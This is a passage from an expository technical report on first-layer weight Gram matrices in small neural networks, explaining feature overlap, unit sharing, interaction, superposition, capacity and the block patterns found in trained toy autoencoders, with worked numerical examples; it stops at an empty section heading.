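# Gram matrices of first-layer weights as a test of feature entanglement in small neural networks

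## What is the first-layer Gram matrix?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. In a small network, a person can inspect all the weights directly. One common method uses the weights that connect the inputs to the first layer of hidden units. Each input has a list of these weights, one per unit, and the researcher computes the inner product of every pair of lists. The resulting table is a Gram matrix, the linear algebra term for a table of all the inner products within a set of vectors.

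Researchers use the Gram matrix to judge whether a network keeps its inputs in separate groups. They usually infer that each group has an isolated code if the non-zero entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and that the code is entangled if those entries spread over the whole matrix. But "entangled" has at least three meanings here. It can mean that two inputs have non-orthogonal weight vectors, that they feed the same hidden unit, or that the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. The Gram matrix measures the first directly, and the other two do not always match it, even in a network with only four units.

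### The network and its two matrices

Take a network with one hidden layer. Its input is a list of n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, the features: the brightness of each pixel, say, or the columns of a spreadsheet. The hidden layer has m units. Unit k forms a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant bₖ (the bias), and passes the result through an activation function φ, a fixed function that is usually nonlinear. A popular choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum over the units:

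f(x) = a₁φ(r₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘφ(rₘ·x + bₘ) + c

Here rₖ is the list of weights going into hidden unit k, aₖ is the unit's output weight, and c is a constant. The lists r₁, …, rₘ are the rows of the m × n first-layer weight matrix W. Column i, written wᵢ, holds the weights from feature i to each hidden unit.

The feature Gram matrix is G = WᵀW, an n × n matrix whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ. A diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is the squared length of column i, so it measures how strongly feature i drives the hidden layer. If it is zero, the network ignores the feature. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two features push the same units mostly in the same direction, negative when they push mostly in opposite directions, and zero when their columns are orthogonal. In this report, two features "overlap" when their off-diagonal entry is non-zero.

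Raising feature i by one moves the units' weighted sums by the vector wᵢ, a squared distance of Gᵢᵢ. Raising features i and j by one together moves them a squared distance of Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ + 2Gᵢⱼ, so the off-diagonal entry Gᵢⱼ measures how much the two movements reinforce or cancel each other. Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks*, describe Gᵢⱼ as the correlation between the effects of two inputs on the next layer. This is a good first description, but the effects are on the weighted sums, before the activation function is applied. Gᵢⱼ is also not a statistical correlation, since it is calculated without data, and it is not confined to values between −1 and 1.

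Dividing Gᵢⱼ by the lengths of columns i and j removes the effect of scale. The result, Gᵢⱼ / √(GᵢᵢGⱼⱼ), is the cosine of the angle between the two columns, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine is undefined if either column is all zeros. Because normalising discards the lengths, a plot of cosines can highlight features the network barely uses. For example, two columns of length 0.01 that point the same way have a cosine of 1 but a Gram entry of only 0.0001. It is therefore worth looking at both the cosines and the Gram entries.

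The unit Gram matrix K = WWᵀ is the m × m table of inner products between the rows of W. Its diagonal entry Kₖₖ is the squared length of the weights into unit k. Its off-diagonal entry Kₖₗ is the inner product of the weights into units k and l, so it is large when the two units weight the same features in the same proportions. If the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, Kₖₗ is the covariance of the two units' weighted sums. Statistical physicists have long worked with these quantities. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), for instance, in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, follow a network's learning through the inner products of its units' weight vectors, divided by the number of inputs. They call these "overlaps", as is normal in their field, whereas in this report an overlap is between features and is an entry of G. Some work uses both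 matrices. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, try to predict a model's training data from its weights alone, using the changes that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) made to WᵀW and WWᵀ.

### Four features by hand

Suppose a network has four features and four hidden units, with these weights:

```
        W                G = WᵀW             K = WWᵀ

   1  1  0  0          1  1  0  0          2  1  0  0
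   0  1  0  0          1  2  0  0          1  1  0  0
   0  0  1  1          0  0  1  1          0  0  2  1
   0  0  0  1          0  0  1  2          0  0  1  1
```

Column 1 of W is (1,0,0,0) and column 2 is (1,1,0,0), so G₁₂ = 1. Column 3 is (0,0,1,0), which shares no non-zero position with either, so G₁₃ and G₂₃ are zero. The remaining entries give two blocks, one with features 1 and 2 and the other with features 3 and 4. A block is a group of features that overlap only with one another. In a real case, you may have to reorder the features before the blocks appear as squares along the diagonal. The cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, both between features 1 and 2 and between features 3 and 4.

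Now change the second row from (0,1,0,0) to (0,1,1,0), so that unit 2 takes feature 3 as well:

```
        W                G = WᵀW

   1  1  0  0          1  1  0  0
   0  1  1  0          1  2  1  0
   0  0  1  1          0  1  2  1
   0  0  0  1          0  0  1  2
```

Adding one weight has joined the two blocks into a single block. Feature 1 overlaps with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4, so the features can no longer be split into groups that don't overlap. But two features in the same block don't always overlap, since G₁₃, G₁₄ and G₂₄ are still zero.

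To find which unit is responsible for which entry, write G as a sum over the hidden units:

G = r₁ᵀr₁ + r₂ᵀr₂ + … + rₘᵀrₘ

Each term is the outer product of a row with itself, an n × n table whose (i, j) entry is Wₖᵢ times Wₖⱼ. In the first network, unit 1 adds 1 to each of the four cells in the upper left block, unit 2 adds 1 only to G₂₂, and units 3 and 4 do the same in the lower right block. In the second network, unit 2's row is instead (0,1,1,0), so its outer product has a 1 in cells (2,2), (2,3), (3,2) and (3,3). Only this unit links features 2 and 3, so removing it would separate the blocks again.

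The decomposition needs W. G alone will not do, since many different sets of rows add up to the same table. Go back to the first network and replace rows 1 and 3 by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2:

```
   row 1:   0.71   0.71   0.71   0.71
   row 2:   0      1      0      0
   row 3:   0.71   0.71  −0.71  −0.71
   row 4:   0      0      0      1
```

Units 1 and 3 now take input from all four features. In the entries of G that pair features 1 and 2 with features 3 and 4, unit 1 contributes ½ and unit 3 contributes −½, so the two cancel. G is unchanged and still has two blocks, but K₁₂ falls from 1 to 0.71 and K₂₃ rises from 0 to 0.71. Two blocks in G therefore show that two groups of weight vectors are orthogonal, but we have to check W to learn whether the groups use different units.

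### Overlap, unit sharing and interaction

Two features share a unit when at least one hidden unit has non-zero weights from both. Features that overlap must share a unit, because their inner product can be non-zero only if at least one of its terms is. But features can share units without overlapping. In the mixed rows above, features 1 and 3 share two units, and the two corresponding terms in their inner product cancel. Such cancellation requires weights of both signs, so if all the weights in W are positive or zero, two features overlap exactly when they share a unit.

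Interaction is a different sort of thing, since it concerns the output. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, a survey of 2021, finds an interaction wherever the value of one feature changes what another feature does to the outcome. In x₁ + x₂ there is none; in x₁x₂ there is. To test a pair, hold all the other inputs fixed, write f(a, b) for the output when the first feature of the pair equals a and the second equals b, and compute the mixed difference:

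f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0)

The terms f(a, b) − f(a, 0) give the effect of raising the second feature from 0 to b while the first stays at a, and the other two terms subtract the effect of the same raise while the first stays at 0. If the expression is zero for every a and b and every setting of the other inputs, then f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0), so the output is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the second feature and a part that doesn't depend on the first. This is the standard formal definition of a pair without interaction, and Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) state it for groups of any size in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. One non-zero value at one setting of the other inputs is enough to prove an interaction, but one zero is little evidence that there is none. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) works out the non-zero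 case for inputs that take only two values.

The zero in the formula is a convention, and any other reference value would work. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, sample both the inputs and the reference values, then average the absolute mixed difference over many draws. One of their test functions, 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅, has a single interacting pair, features 1 and 2. In an ordinary network with seven hidden layers trained on this function, that pair accounted for only 31.0 per cent of the total measured interaction strength. The rest came from pairs whose effects are additive in the target function. An interaction as defined here is therefore a property of the trained network and may not be present in the task.

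In a network with one hidden layer, two features can interact only if some unit takes both as input. Otherwise, each term in the sum for f depends on at most one of them, so f splits into a part that doesn't depend on the first feature and a part that doesn't depend on the second. Tsang and colleagues prove the general version for deeper networks, where interacting features must meet at a common unit before the output. They add that a common unit usually, but not always, creates an interaction. In the chain network above, features 1 and 3 are in the same block, but no unit takes both, so with one hidden layer they cannot interact whatever the biases and output weights are.

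The cases below use the four-unit networks with ReLU units. All output weights are 1, biases are 0 unless the row gives another value, and the other inputs are 0. The last column gives the mixed difference at a = b = 1.

| Network and pair | Overlap (entry of G) | Shared units | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, features 1 and 3 | 0 | none | 0 |
| First network, features 1 and 2 | 1 | unit 1 | 0 |
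| First network with bias −1 on unit 1, features 1 and 2 | 1 | unit 1 | 1 |
| Network with mixed rows, features 1 and 3 | 0 | units 1 and 3 | −0.71 |

The second and third cases differ only in their bias. With no bias, unit 1 receives 2, 1, 1 and 0 at the four points. None of these is negative, so the unit simply adds its inputs. (If inputs can be negative, this network also has an interaction, since its mixed difference is −1 at a = 1, b = −1.) With a bias of −1, the unit fires only when both features are on, like a logical "and". The last case has an interaction but no overlap. So in this kind of network, overlap and interaction each require unit sharing, but neither requires the other.

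Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so in most trained networks every pair of features shares every unit, and checking for shared units can't distinguish one pair from another. Tsang and colleagues therefore use a score instead. For each first-layer unit, they take an average of the absolute weights from the features in question, using a type of average that is zero if any of those weights is zero. They then multiply it by an upper bound on how strongly the unit can affect the output. With a single hidden layer, that bound is |aₖ| for activation functions such as the ReLU. The entries of G are also computed from W, but they keep the signs of the weights, so contributions from different units can cancel, and they omit the output weights.

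### Superposition, polysemantic units and the activation function

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually orthogonal non-zero vectors. If a network gives non-zero weight vectors to more features than it has hidden units, some of those vectors must overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made it a standard topic in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The smallest example has two features and one unit, with weights 1 and −1, so G has 1 on its diagonal and −1 off it. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the hidden layer looks a little as though others were active too (or, with the opposed weights here, as though the other feature had a negative value). Interference is a small problem if features are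 sparse, meaning that each is zero most of the time, because two features then seldom need the same dimension at once.

Superposition always produces overlap between columns, but columns can also overlap without it. The first network above has four features, four units and several non-zero off-diagonal entries, but its four columns are linearly independent, so the network has not compressed its features into fewer dimensions.

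A polysemantic unit is a hidden unit that responds to several unrelated features. Polysemanticity is a property of the weight matrix's rows, while superposition is a property of its columns. If there are more features than units and every feature has a non-zero column, at least one unit must respond to two or more features. Superposition therefore leads to shared units, which are polysemantic whenever the features they share are unrelated. Polysemantic units can also occur without superposition, as in the network with mixed rows, where two units respond to every feature even though there is a dimension for each. Whether features are "unrelated" is a judgement about what the inputs represent and can't be determined from any matrix.

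Whether a single hidden unit means anything depends on the activation function. Without one, the output is a weighted sum of the entries of Wx. We can then replace W by OW, where O is a rotation matrix, and rotate the output weights to match. The network still computes the same function, but every unit has different weights, so it makes no sense to ask what unit 3 is for. An activation function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom, because the output weights generally cannot undo a rotation applied before the function acts. Elhage and colleagues call the units of such a layer a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a unit is for, but they warn that it does not guarantee that features line up with units.

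Rotating the first-layer weights W by any rotation O leaves G unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. This is true whether or not the layer has an activation function. The network with mixed rows is an example, since its rows 1 and 3 are a rotation of the original rows 1 and 3. Without an activation function, a matching change to the output weights would have made the two networks compute the same function. With ReLU units and the output weights in the table, features 1 and 3 interact in one network but not in the other, although both networks have the same G.

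### Where the practice comes from

Two lines of research, both from 2022, made the matrix popular. One is the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, small networks trained to compress a list of features into a narrow hidden layer and then reconstruct it. They displayed the trained networks as coloured plots of the features-by-features matrix WᵀW. This suited their main model, which had no activation function on the hidden layer and used the same weights for input and output, so that its output was ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Since G = WᵀW is part of that formula, the plot and the biases beside it described the whole network. When they put a ReLU on the hidden layer, they instead plotted W itself, feature against unit. When they also let the outgoing weights differ from the incoming ones, they noted that studying the product of the two matrices was no longer enough. Later researchers have sometimes used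 the WᵀW plot for networks that differ from the main model.

The other line of work is the theory of feature learning, which studies how training changes the features a network picks out of its input. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, named WᵀW the "neural feature matrix" and conjectured that in a trained network it is proportional to a matrix built from the output's gradients. They looked mostly at the diagonal and the leading eigenvector, which is the direction in input space that the layer amplifies most. For image inputs, the diagonal has one entry per pixel and can be shown as a picture. In a network trained to detect glasses in photographs of faces, this picture showed a pair of glasses. In a second network, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights, so the matrix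 stayed the same, and the test error was markedly higher.

Some people who doubt the conjecture still use the name "neural feature matrix". *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), for example, uses it while proposing a different law for what the matrix converges to. Cha and colleagues prefer "weight Gram matrix", and they tested directly how much of learning passes through it. At each training step, they removed the part of the weight update that leaves WᵀW unchanged to first order and kept the rest. Three-layer networks trained this way matched or beat ordinarily trained ones on three image datasets (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10) and did slightly worse on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that the changes that matter in training show up in the Gram matrix. But the networks still computed with W, so the test doesn't show how much of the finished function a reader could recover from G.

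## What patterns appear in trained toy networks?

The toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues compresses its input and then reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Since G = WᵀW, any pattern in G directly affects the output, and we can usually work out why training produced it.

### The toy autoencoder

The hidden layer has fewer dimensions than there are features, so m is smaller than n. The network's reconstruction of feature i is

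x′ᵢ = ReLU(Gᵢᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Gᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ)

The diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ measures how strongly feature i reaches its own output, and Gᵢⱼ measures how strongly feature j leaks into output i. Ideally, G would be the identity matrix. But the identity has rank n, while G = WᵀW has rank at most m < n, so training can only approximate it. The patterns below are different ways of doing so.

Elhage and colleagues trained the network on artificial data. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the basic version the features are independent. The loss, which training minimises, is a weighted squared error:

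L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The loss multiplies the error on feature i by its importance Iᵢ, so the same error adds ten times as much to the loss if the feature is ten times as important.

### From a diagonal matrix to opposite pairs

*Toy Models of Superposition* first trains a network with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions at several levels of sparsity, and compares it with a linear version that has no final ReLU. Each feature is 30 per cent less important than the one before it (Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ).

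When every feature is always active, both the linear and ReLU versions represent each of the five most important features in its own dimension, and the other fifteen are not represented. G is then diagonal, with five ones followed by fifteen zeros. The linear version stays like this at every sparsity, but in the ReLU version more features get non-zero columns as the data become sparser. Overlaps appear first among the less important features and reach the most important ones only at higher sparsity.

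At first these overlaps are antipodal pairs: two features whose columns point in exactly opposite directions, as in the opening section's example with weights 1 and −1. Each pair forms a small block in G. At higher sparsity, arrangements of more features replace the pairs. A larger run, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9ⁱ, produced essentially the same patterns.

The linear version never uses overlap because it always has to pay for it. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, its expected loss is

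Σᵢ Iᵢ[(1 − Gᵢᵢ)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Gᵢⱼ²]

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises with the magnitude of every off-diagonal entry. Drawing on earlier work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues conclude that once the network represents as many features as it has dimensions, adding another always raises the second term by more than it lowers the first.

### Why an entry of −1 can be harmless

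The ReLU changes the second term. An antipodal pair with weights 1 and −1 on one hidden dimension and no biases has outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, the first output is 0.8 and the second is ReLU(−0.8) = 0, so both are correct. G₁₂ = −1, the most negative overlap two unit-length columns can have, therefore causes no error when only one of the two features is active.

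Errors occur when both features are active. If their values are 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.5. In general, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values.

Suppose that both features in the pair have importance 1 and each is active with probability p. Both are active with probability p², and their squared errors then add up to 1/3 on average, so the expected loss is p²/3. If the network instead gives the dimension to one feature and outputs the best constant for the other, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 without, so sharing reduces it to roughly a nineteenth.

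The same argument works for a network of any width. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) start with m features in m orthogonal dimensions and add one more, pointing in the opposite direction to the last. Representing the new feature reduces error whenever it is active, so the reduction is proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active. The overlap adds error only when both opposing features are active, which makes the increase proportional to p². So if independent features are sparse enough, a code without overlap is never the best one.

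Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks with two features and one dimension for each combination of two settings: how often the features were active, and the second feature's importance, which ranged from a tenth to ten times the first's. The networks either ignored the second feature, represented both features in the one dimension, or gave the dimension to the second feature alone. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp because each outcome has its own loss curve, and the best solution jumps from one outcome to another where their curves cross. A small change in the data can therefore produce a very different G.

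Positive overlaps can cause errors in the output. If only feature j is active and Gᵢⱼ is 0.3, output i receives 0.3xⱼ, although its correct value is zero. A negative bias can remove a small error of this kind, but it also lowers output i when feature i is active, so the weights have to compensate.

This difference between the signs is one reason for blocks. In m dimensions, at most 2m non-zero vectors can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative, and 2m vectors fit only as m opposite pairs along perpendicular axes. More generally, a standard result in geometry is that any set of non-zero vectors without positive overlaps splits into mutually orthogonal groups, each with at most one more vector than the number of dimensions it spans. A group can be a pair on a line, a triangle in a plane or a tetrahedron in three-dimensional space, but not a pentagon in a plane. If a network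 represents five features in three dimensions without positive overlaps, G must therefore have at least two blocks.

### Capacity

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. A feature's column has a length near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 otherwise, so the sum of G's diagonal roughly equals the number of represented features. Dividing the 30 dimensions by this number gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature. As the data became sparser, this average fell unevenly, staying for a while at 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsity, at 1/2, where all the features were in antipodal pairs.

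Capacity is the corresponding measure for a single feature:

Cᵢ = Gᵢᵢ² / (Gᵢ₁² + Gᵢ₂² + … + Gᵢₙ²)

The numerator is the square of the diagonal entry, and the denominator is the sum of squares along the row. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and a feature with an all-zero column is assigned 0. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "dimensionality". The name "capacity" comes from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which also interprets the quantity statistically. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between feature i and the ith entry of WᵀWx. A capacity of 1/2 then means that feature i accounts for half the variance of that entry, and other features account for the rest.

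For unit-length columns, we need only the cosines between them:

| Arrangement | Other entries in the row of G | Sum of squares in the row | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle in a plane | −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron in three dimensions | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon in a plane | 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 | 2.5 | 2/5 |

In each case the capacity is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the capacity of every feature in their trained networks, the points clustered at these four values, at 3/8 (eight features in three dimensions, arranged as a square antiprism) and at 0. In a network whose features all ended up in pairs, the capacities of some features jumped from one value to another during training, and the loss dropped at the same moments.

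The pentagon is the only row in the table with positive entries. Elhage and colleagues found that networks with pentagons had slightly negative biases, which cut off some of the positive leak, and that column lengths adjusted to match.

The capacities in a layer add up to at most m, and they can add up to less, as they do in the first four-unit network from the opening section. In each of its blocks, one feature has a diagonal entry of 1, the other has 2, and the overlap is 1. Their capacities are 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5. The total over both blocks is 2.6, less than the layer's four dimensions, because the two columns in each block overlap when they could have been perpendicular.

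Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss would fall if the feature had slightly more capacity. At the best allocation, this benefit is the same for all features with a capacity between 0 and 1. A feature gets a full dimension if its benefit is still above that common level at a capacity of 1, and no capacity if its benefit is already below that level at 0. In their models, sparse features have diminishing returns, meaning the first half of a dimension reduces the loss more than the second, so sharing dimensions gives a lower loss. Dense features have increasing returns, so each gets a full dimension or none, which agrees with the diagonal G in the first sweep.

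### What follows when a layer uses all its capacity

Scherlis and colleagues call W efficient if its capacities add up to m, and they prove that W is efficient exactly when it has the form

W = QBP

P is a permutation that reorders the features. B is block-diagonal, and its kth block is √λₖRₖ, where λₖ is a positive number and Rₖ is semi-orthogonal, meaning that its rows have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. (The paper gives the block's scale as λₖ, but its formula for the capacities requires √λₖ.) Q is a rotation of the hidden space and cancels when we compute G. After reordering, the kth block of G is λₖRₖᵀRₖ, and the capacity of each feature in it is its diagonal entry divided by λₖ.

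The hidden space divides into perpendicular subspaces, each with its own set of features. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a tegum product, which combines smaller shapes in perpendicular subspaces into a larger one. Within each subspace, the squares of the columns' projections onto a direction add up to the same number, λₖ, whichever direction in the subspace we choose.

An example in *Spectral Superposition* by Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form a pair along the remaining axis:

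```
                W                               G = WᵀW

  0.50   0.50  −1.00   0    0         1.0  −0.5  −0.5   0    0
  0.87  −0.87   0      0    0        −0.5   1.0  −0.5   0    0
  0      0      0      1   −1        −0.5  −0.5   1.0   0    0
                                      0     0     0     1   −1
                                      0     0     0    −1    1
```

The first three features each have a capacity of 2/3 and the other two each have 1/2, for a total of 3, so the layer is efficient. Elhage and colleagues found the same combination in their trained networks. The points lay at 2/3 and 1/2, rather than at the 3/5 that an equal split among the five features would give.

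Ivanov and colleagues have a short proof that an efficient layer must look like this. It uses the unit Gram matrix K = WWᵀ, assumed to have full rank. The denominator of the capacity equals wᵢᵀKwᵢ, so Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴/(wᵢᵀKwᵢ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds an inner product by the lengths of its two vectors, gives

Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ

The right-hand sides sum to m over all features. The capacities can therefore sum to m only if the inequality is an equality for every feature with a non-zero column. This requires each such column to be an eigenvector of K, meaning that Kwᵢ = λwᵢ for some number λ. K is symmetric, so eigenvectors with different λ are orthogonal, which separates the features into groups by λ. Within the subspace of one group, K multiplies every vector by λ, which is the balance condition above. In the example, K is diagonal with entries 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so λ is 1.5 for the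 triangle and 2 for the pair.

This grouping can be coarser than the blocks of G. Two perpendicular antipodal pairs of unit length both have λ = 2, so grouping by eigenvalue puts all four features together, even though G has two blocks.

To see how close training comes to efficiency, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 features each, 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The capacities added up to approximately m throughout, so the theorem describes these networks well but not exactly. The shortfalls were small and were largest at high sparsity, where the columns of some features spread over several eigenvalues. Ivanov and colleagues have tested the claim about full capacity only in toy models. They also note that their results are unusually clean because an autoencoder with shared weights learns only through its Gram matrix.

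### Small blocks and large blocks

The theorem does not say how many blocks there are. One block that covers the whole matrix also has the form QBP, and it can use the capacity just as fully as many small ones. Compare two ways of placing four unit vectors in a plane:

```
   two opposite pairs            directions 0°, 45°, 90°, 135°

    1   −1    0    0              1      0.71   0     −0.71
   −1    1    0    0              0.71   1      0.71   0
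    0    0    1   −1              0      0.71   1      0.71
    0    0   −1    1             −0.71   0      0.71   1
```

The squared entries in each row sum to 2 in both matrices, so every feature has a capacity of 1/2 and both layers are efficient. But the first matrix has two blocks, while the second has one because its features form a ring in which each overlaps with two others. Here, one strong overlap reduces a feature's capacity by the same amount as two weaker ones. A diffuse G is therefore not evidence that features are packed inefficiently.

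Scherlis and colleagues prove that a network with a single large block can divide capacity among its features in any way, as long as no feature gets more than 1 and the total is m. But the squared length of each feature's column must be proportional to the feature's capacity, so a feature with a longer column also has more capacity. With small blocks, the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number, because a subspace has a whole number of dimensions. But the network can scale each block separately without changing any capacities.

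A feature can also leave its block. If its column grows relative to the others while the layer stays efficient, the feature's capacity rises and its column becomes closer to orthogonal to the others. When its capacity reaches 1, the feature forms its own block, and the length of its column is no longer constrained.

The arrangement depends on the loss. The toy autoencoders often have many small blocks. Scherlis and colleagues also trained their own network, with squared activations and a single output, and it always had one large block, apart from features that it ignored or represented in full. In that network, the lengths that minimise the loss are already proportional to the capacities, so having a large block does not increase the loss. They suggest that this proportionality would constrain the toy autoencoder, and that freely scaled small blocks avoid the constraint. The phase diagrams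 reflect this difference. As a feature becomes more important, its capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1 in their network, but stays near 1/2 over a large region in the autoencoder.

Jermyn (2022) gives a different explanation in *Toy Models and Tegum Products*. Splitting the space into k perpendicular subspaces makes most pairs of features exactly orthogonal, but it crowds the features within each subspace, so they overlap more strongly. Suppose the penalty for an overlap grows roughly as its size to the power α. If α is small, the total penalty depends mainly on how many pairs overlap, which favours many subspaces. If α is large, the worst overlaps dominate, which favours few subspaces or only one. After a commenter found an error in his original formula for the best k, Jermyn replaced it with a numerical calculation for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. In that calculation, the best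 k falls as α rises and reaches one when α is slightly above 2.

When features are very sparse, the biases become negative and erase small leaks, so only the largest overlaps do harm. This corresponds to a large α and fits the observation that larger shapes replace pairs as sparsity rises. Jermyn's argument explains why many zeros in G are useful, but it doesn't explain why they should form blocks. Neel Nanda pointed out in the comments that eight vectors spaced at 45° in a plane have many orthogonal pairs but don't split into groups, and Jermyn agreed that some other arrangement might do better than a split. The signs of the overlaps, which Jermyn's calculation leaves out, partly explain the blocks, because a split into orthogonal groups is unavoidable when no overlaps are positive. There is no equally simple explanation for arrangements with positive overlaps, such as the pentagon.

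Small changes in the data can also change the blocks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 per cent of the time, and got a regular pentagon, which is a single block. When they made one feature rarer, the other four moved towards it. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's column went to zero. Training often stopped at a worse arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The pattern from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

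### Which features end up in the same block?

In the toy autoencoder, features in the same block are often ones that are seldom active at the same time, because overlap between such features adds little to the loss. Overlap adds much more when the features are often active together.

Elhage and colleagues tested sets of features that are always active together and sets in which only one feature can be active at a time. Features that occur together tended to get orthogonal columns. When there was too little room for that, their columns were close together, with a positive overlap. With even less room, two such features a and b merged, so that the network represented their normalised sum, (a + b)/√2, but not their difference. Mutually exclusive features tended to overlap negatively.

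In one experiment, a network represented six features in three dimensions, with the features divided into two sets of three that occur together. Training usually produced an octahedron, with three perpendicular antipodal pairs that each contained one feature from each set. G then has three blocks, one for each pair, so the blocks do not match the sets of features that occur together in the data. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the part of G within each set was nearly diagonal even though the network as a whole was in superposition.

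The pattern also depends on the width of the hidden layer. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes autoencoders for the twelve months of the year, whose correlations follow the calendar cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the columns lay on a circle in calendar order, so neighbouring months overlapped positively. From six dimensions upwards, where there is room for twelve vectors as opposite pairs, the months formed antipodal pairs, which appear in G as two-feature blocks. With twelve dimensions, the weights approached the identity, so G was close to diagonal and no longer showed the calendar. The circle also appeared in a 1,000-dimensional autoencoder trained on real text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

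Ivanov and colleagues draw a related distinction between two reasons for overlap. Unrelated features that seldom occur together may overlap to save space, whereas the days of the week may overlap because their cyclic order is useful to the network. Both produce off-diagonal entries in G, and we can't tell them apart from those entries alone. We also need to know how the features behave in the data.

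### Partial and full representation

The geometric shapes come mostly from networks in which very few features are active at once. Guo and colleagues studied the same autoencoder with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. They varied the number of dimensions and counted the represented features with a formula that needs only the diagonal of G: (Σᵢ Gᵢᵢ)² / Σᵢ Gᵢᵢ². If k features have equal diagonal entries and the rest have zero, the formula gives k.

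In narrow networks, some features were represented by weight columns with a length of about 1, while the others had columns with a length near 0. This happened even though all the features were equally important and equally likely to be active. As the width increased, more features were represented, until at a critical width all of them were. Guo and colleagues call the two sides of this transition partial and full representation. The represented features outnumbered the dimensions even under partial representation, so the network was in superposition on both sides of the transition.

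The transition comes from a simple comparison. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it adds noise from its overlaps with all the other active features, and this noise falls as the network gets wider. It becomes worthwhile to represent everything once the second cost drops below the first. When many features are active but they are still a small fraction of the total, the critical width grows as

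m* ~ E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. For 10,000 features with 50 active, E log(n/E) is about 265, and the formula leaves out a constant factor that depends on how much the features' values vary. Well below the critical width, the loss is proportional to E and hardly depends on the width. Well above it, the loss falls as 1/m and grows approximately as E².

When some features were active more often than others, the rarest were the last to be represented, which raised the critical width. More frequent features took up a larger share of the hidden space and received less noise. But their columns were slightly shorter, so the diagonal of G is a poor guide to how much of that space a feature takes up.

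In partial representation, G has a diffuse block surrounded by rows of near-zeros. Those rows belong to features the network has dropped, not to features with their own separate code, as their near-zero diagonal entries confirm. In full representation, small off-diagonal entries are spread across the whole matrix. If 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions as evenly as possible, a typical cosine between two columns is only about 0.03, and each feature has a capacity of 1/10. Each overlap is small, but together they make up nine tenths of each row's sum of squares.

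The theory behind the formula treats the overlaps as random noise, so it can't predict whether the represented features also form small groups. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the restricted kinds of correlation they considered. They have not tested other architectures or losses.

### Sharing without a shortage of units

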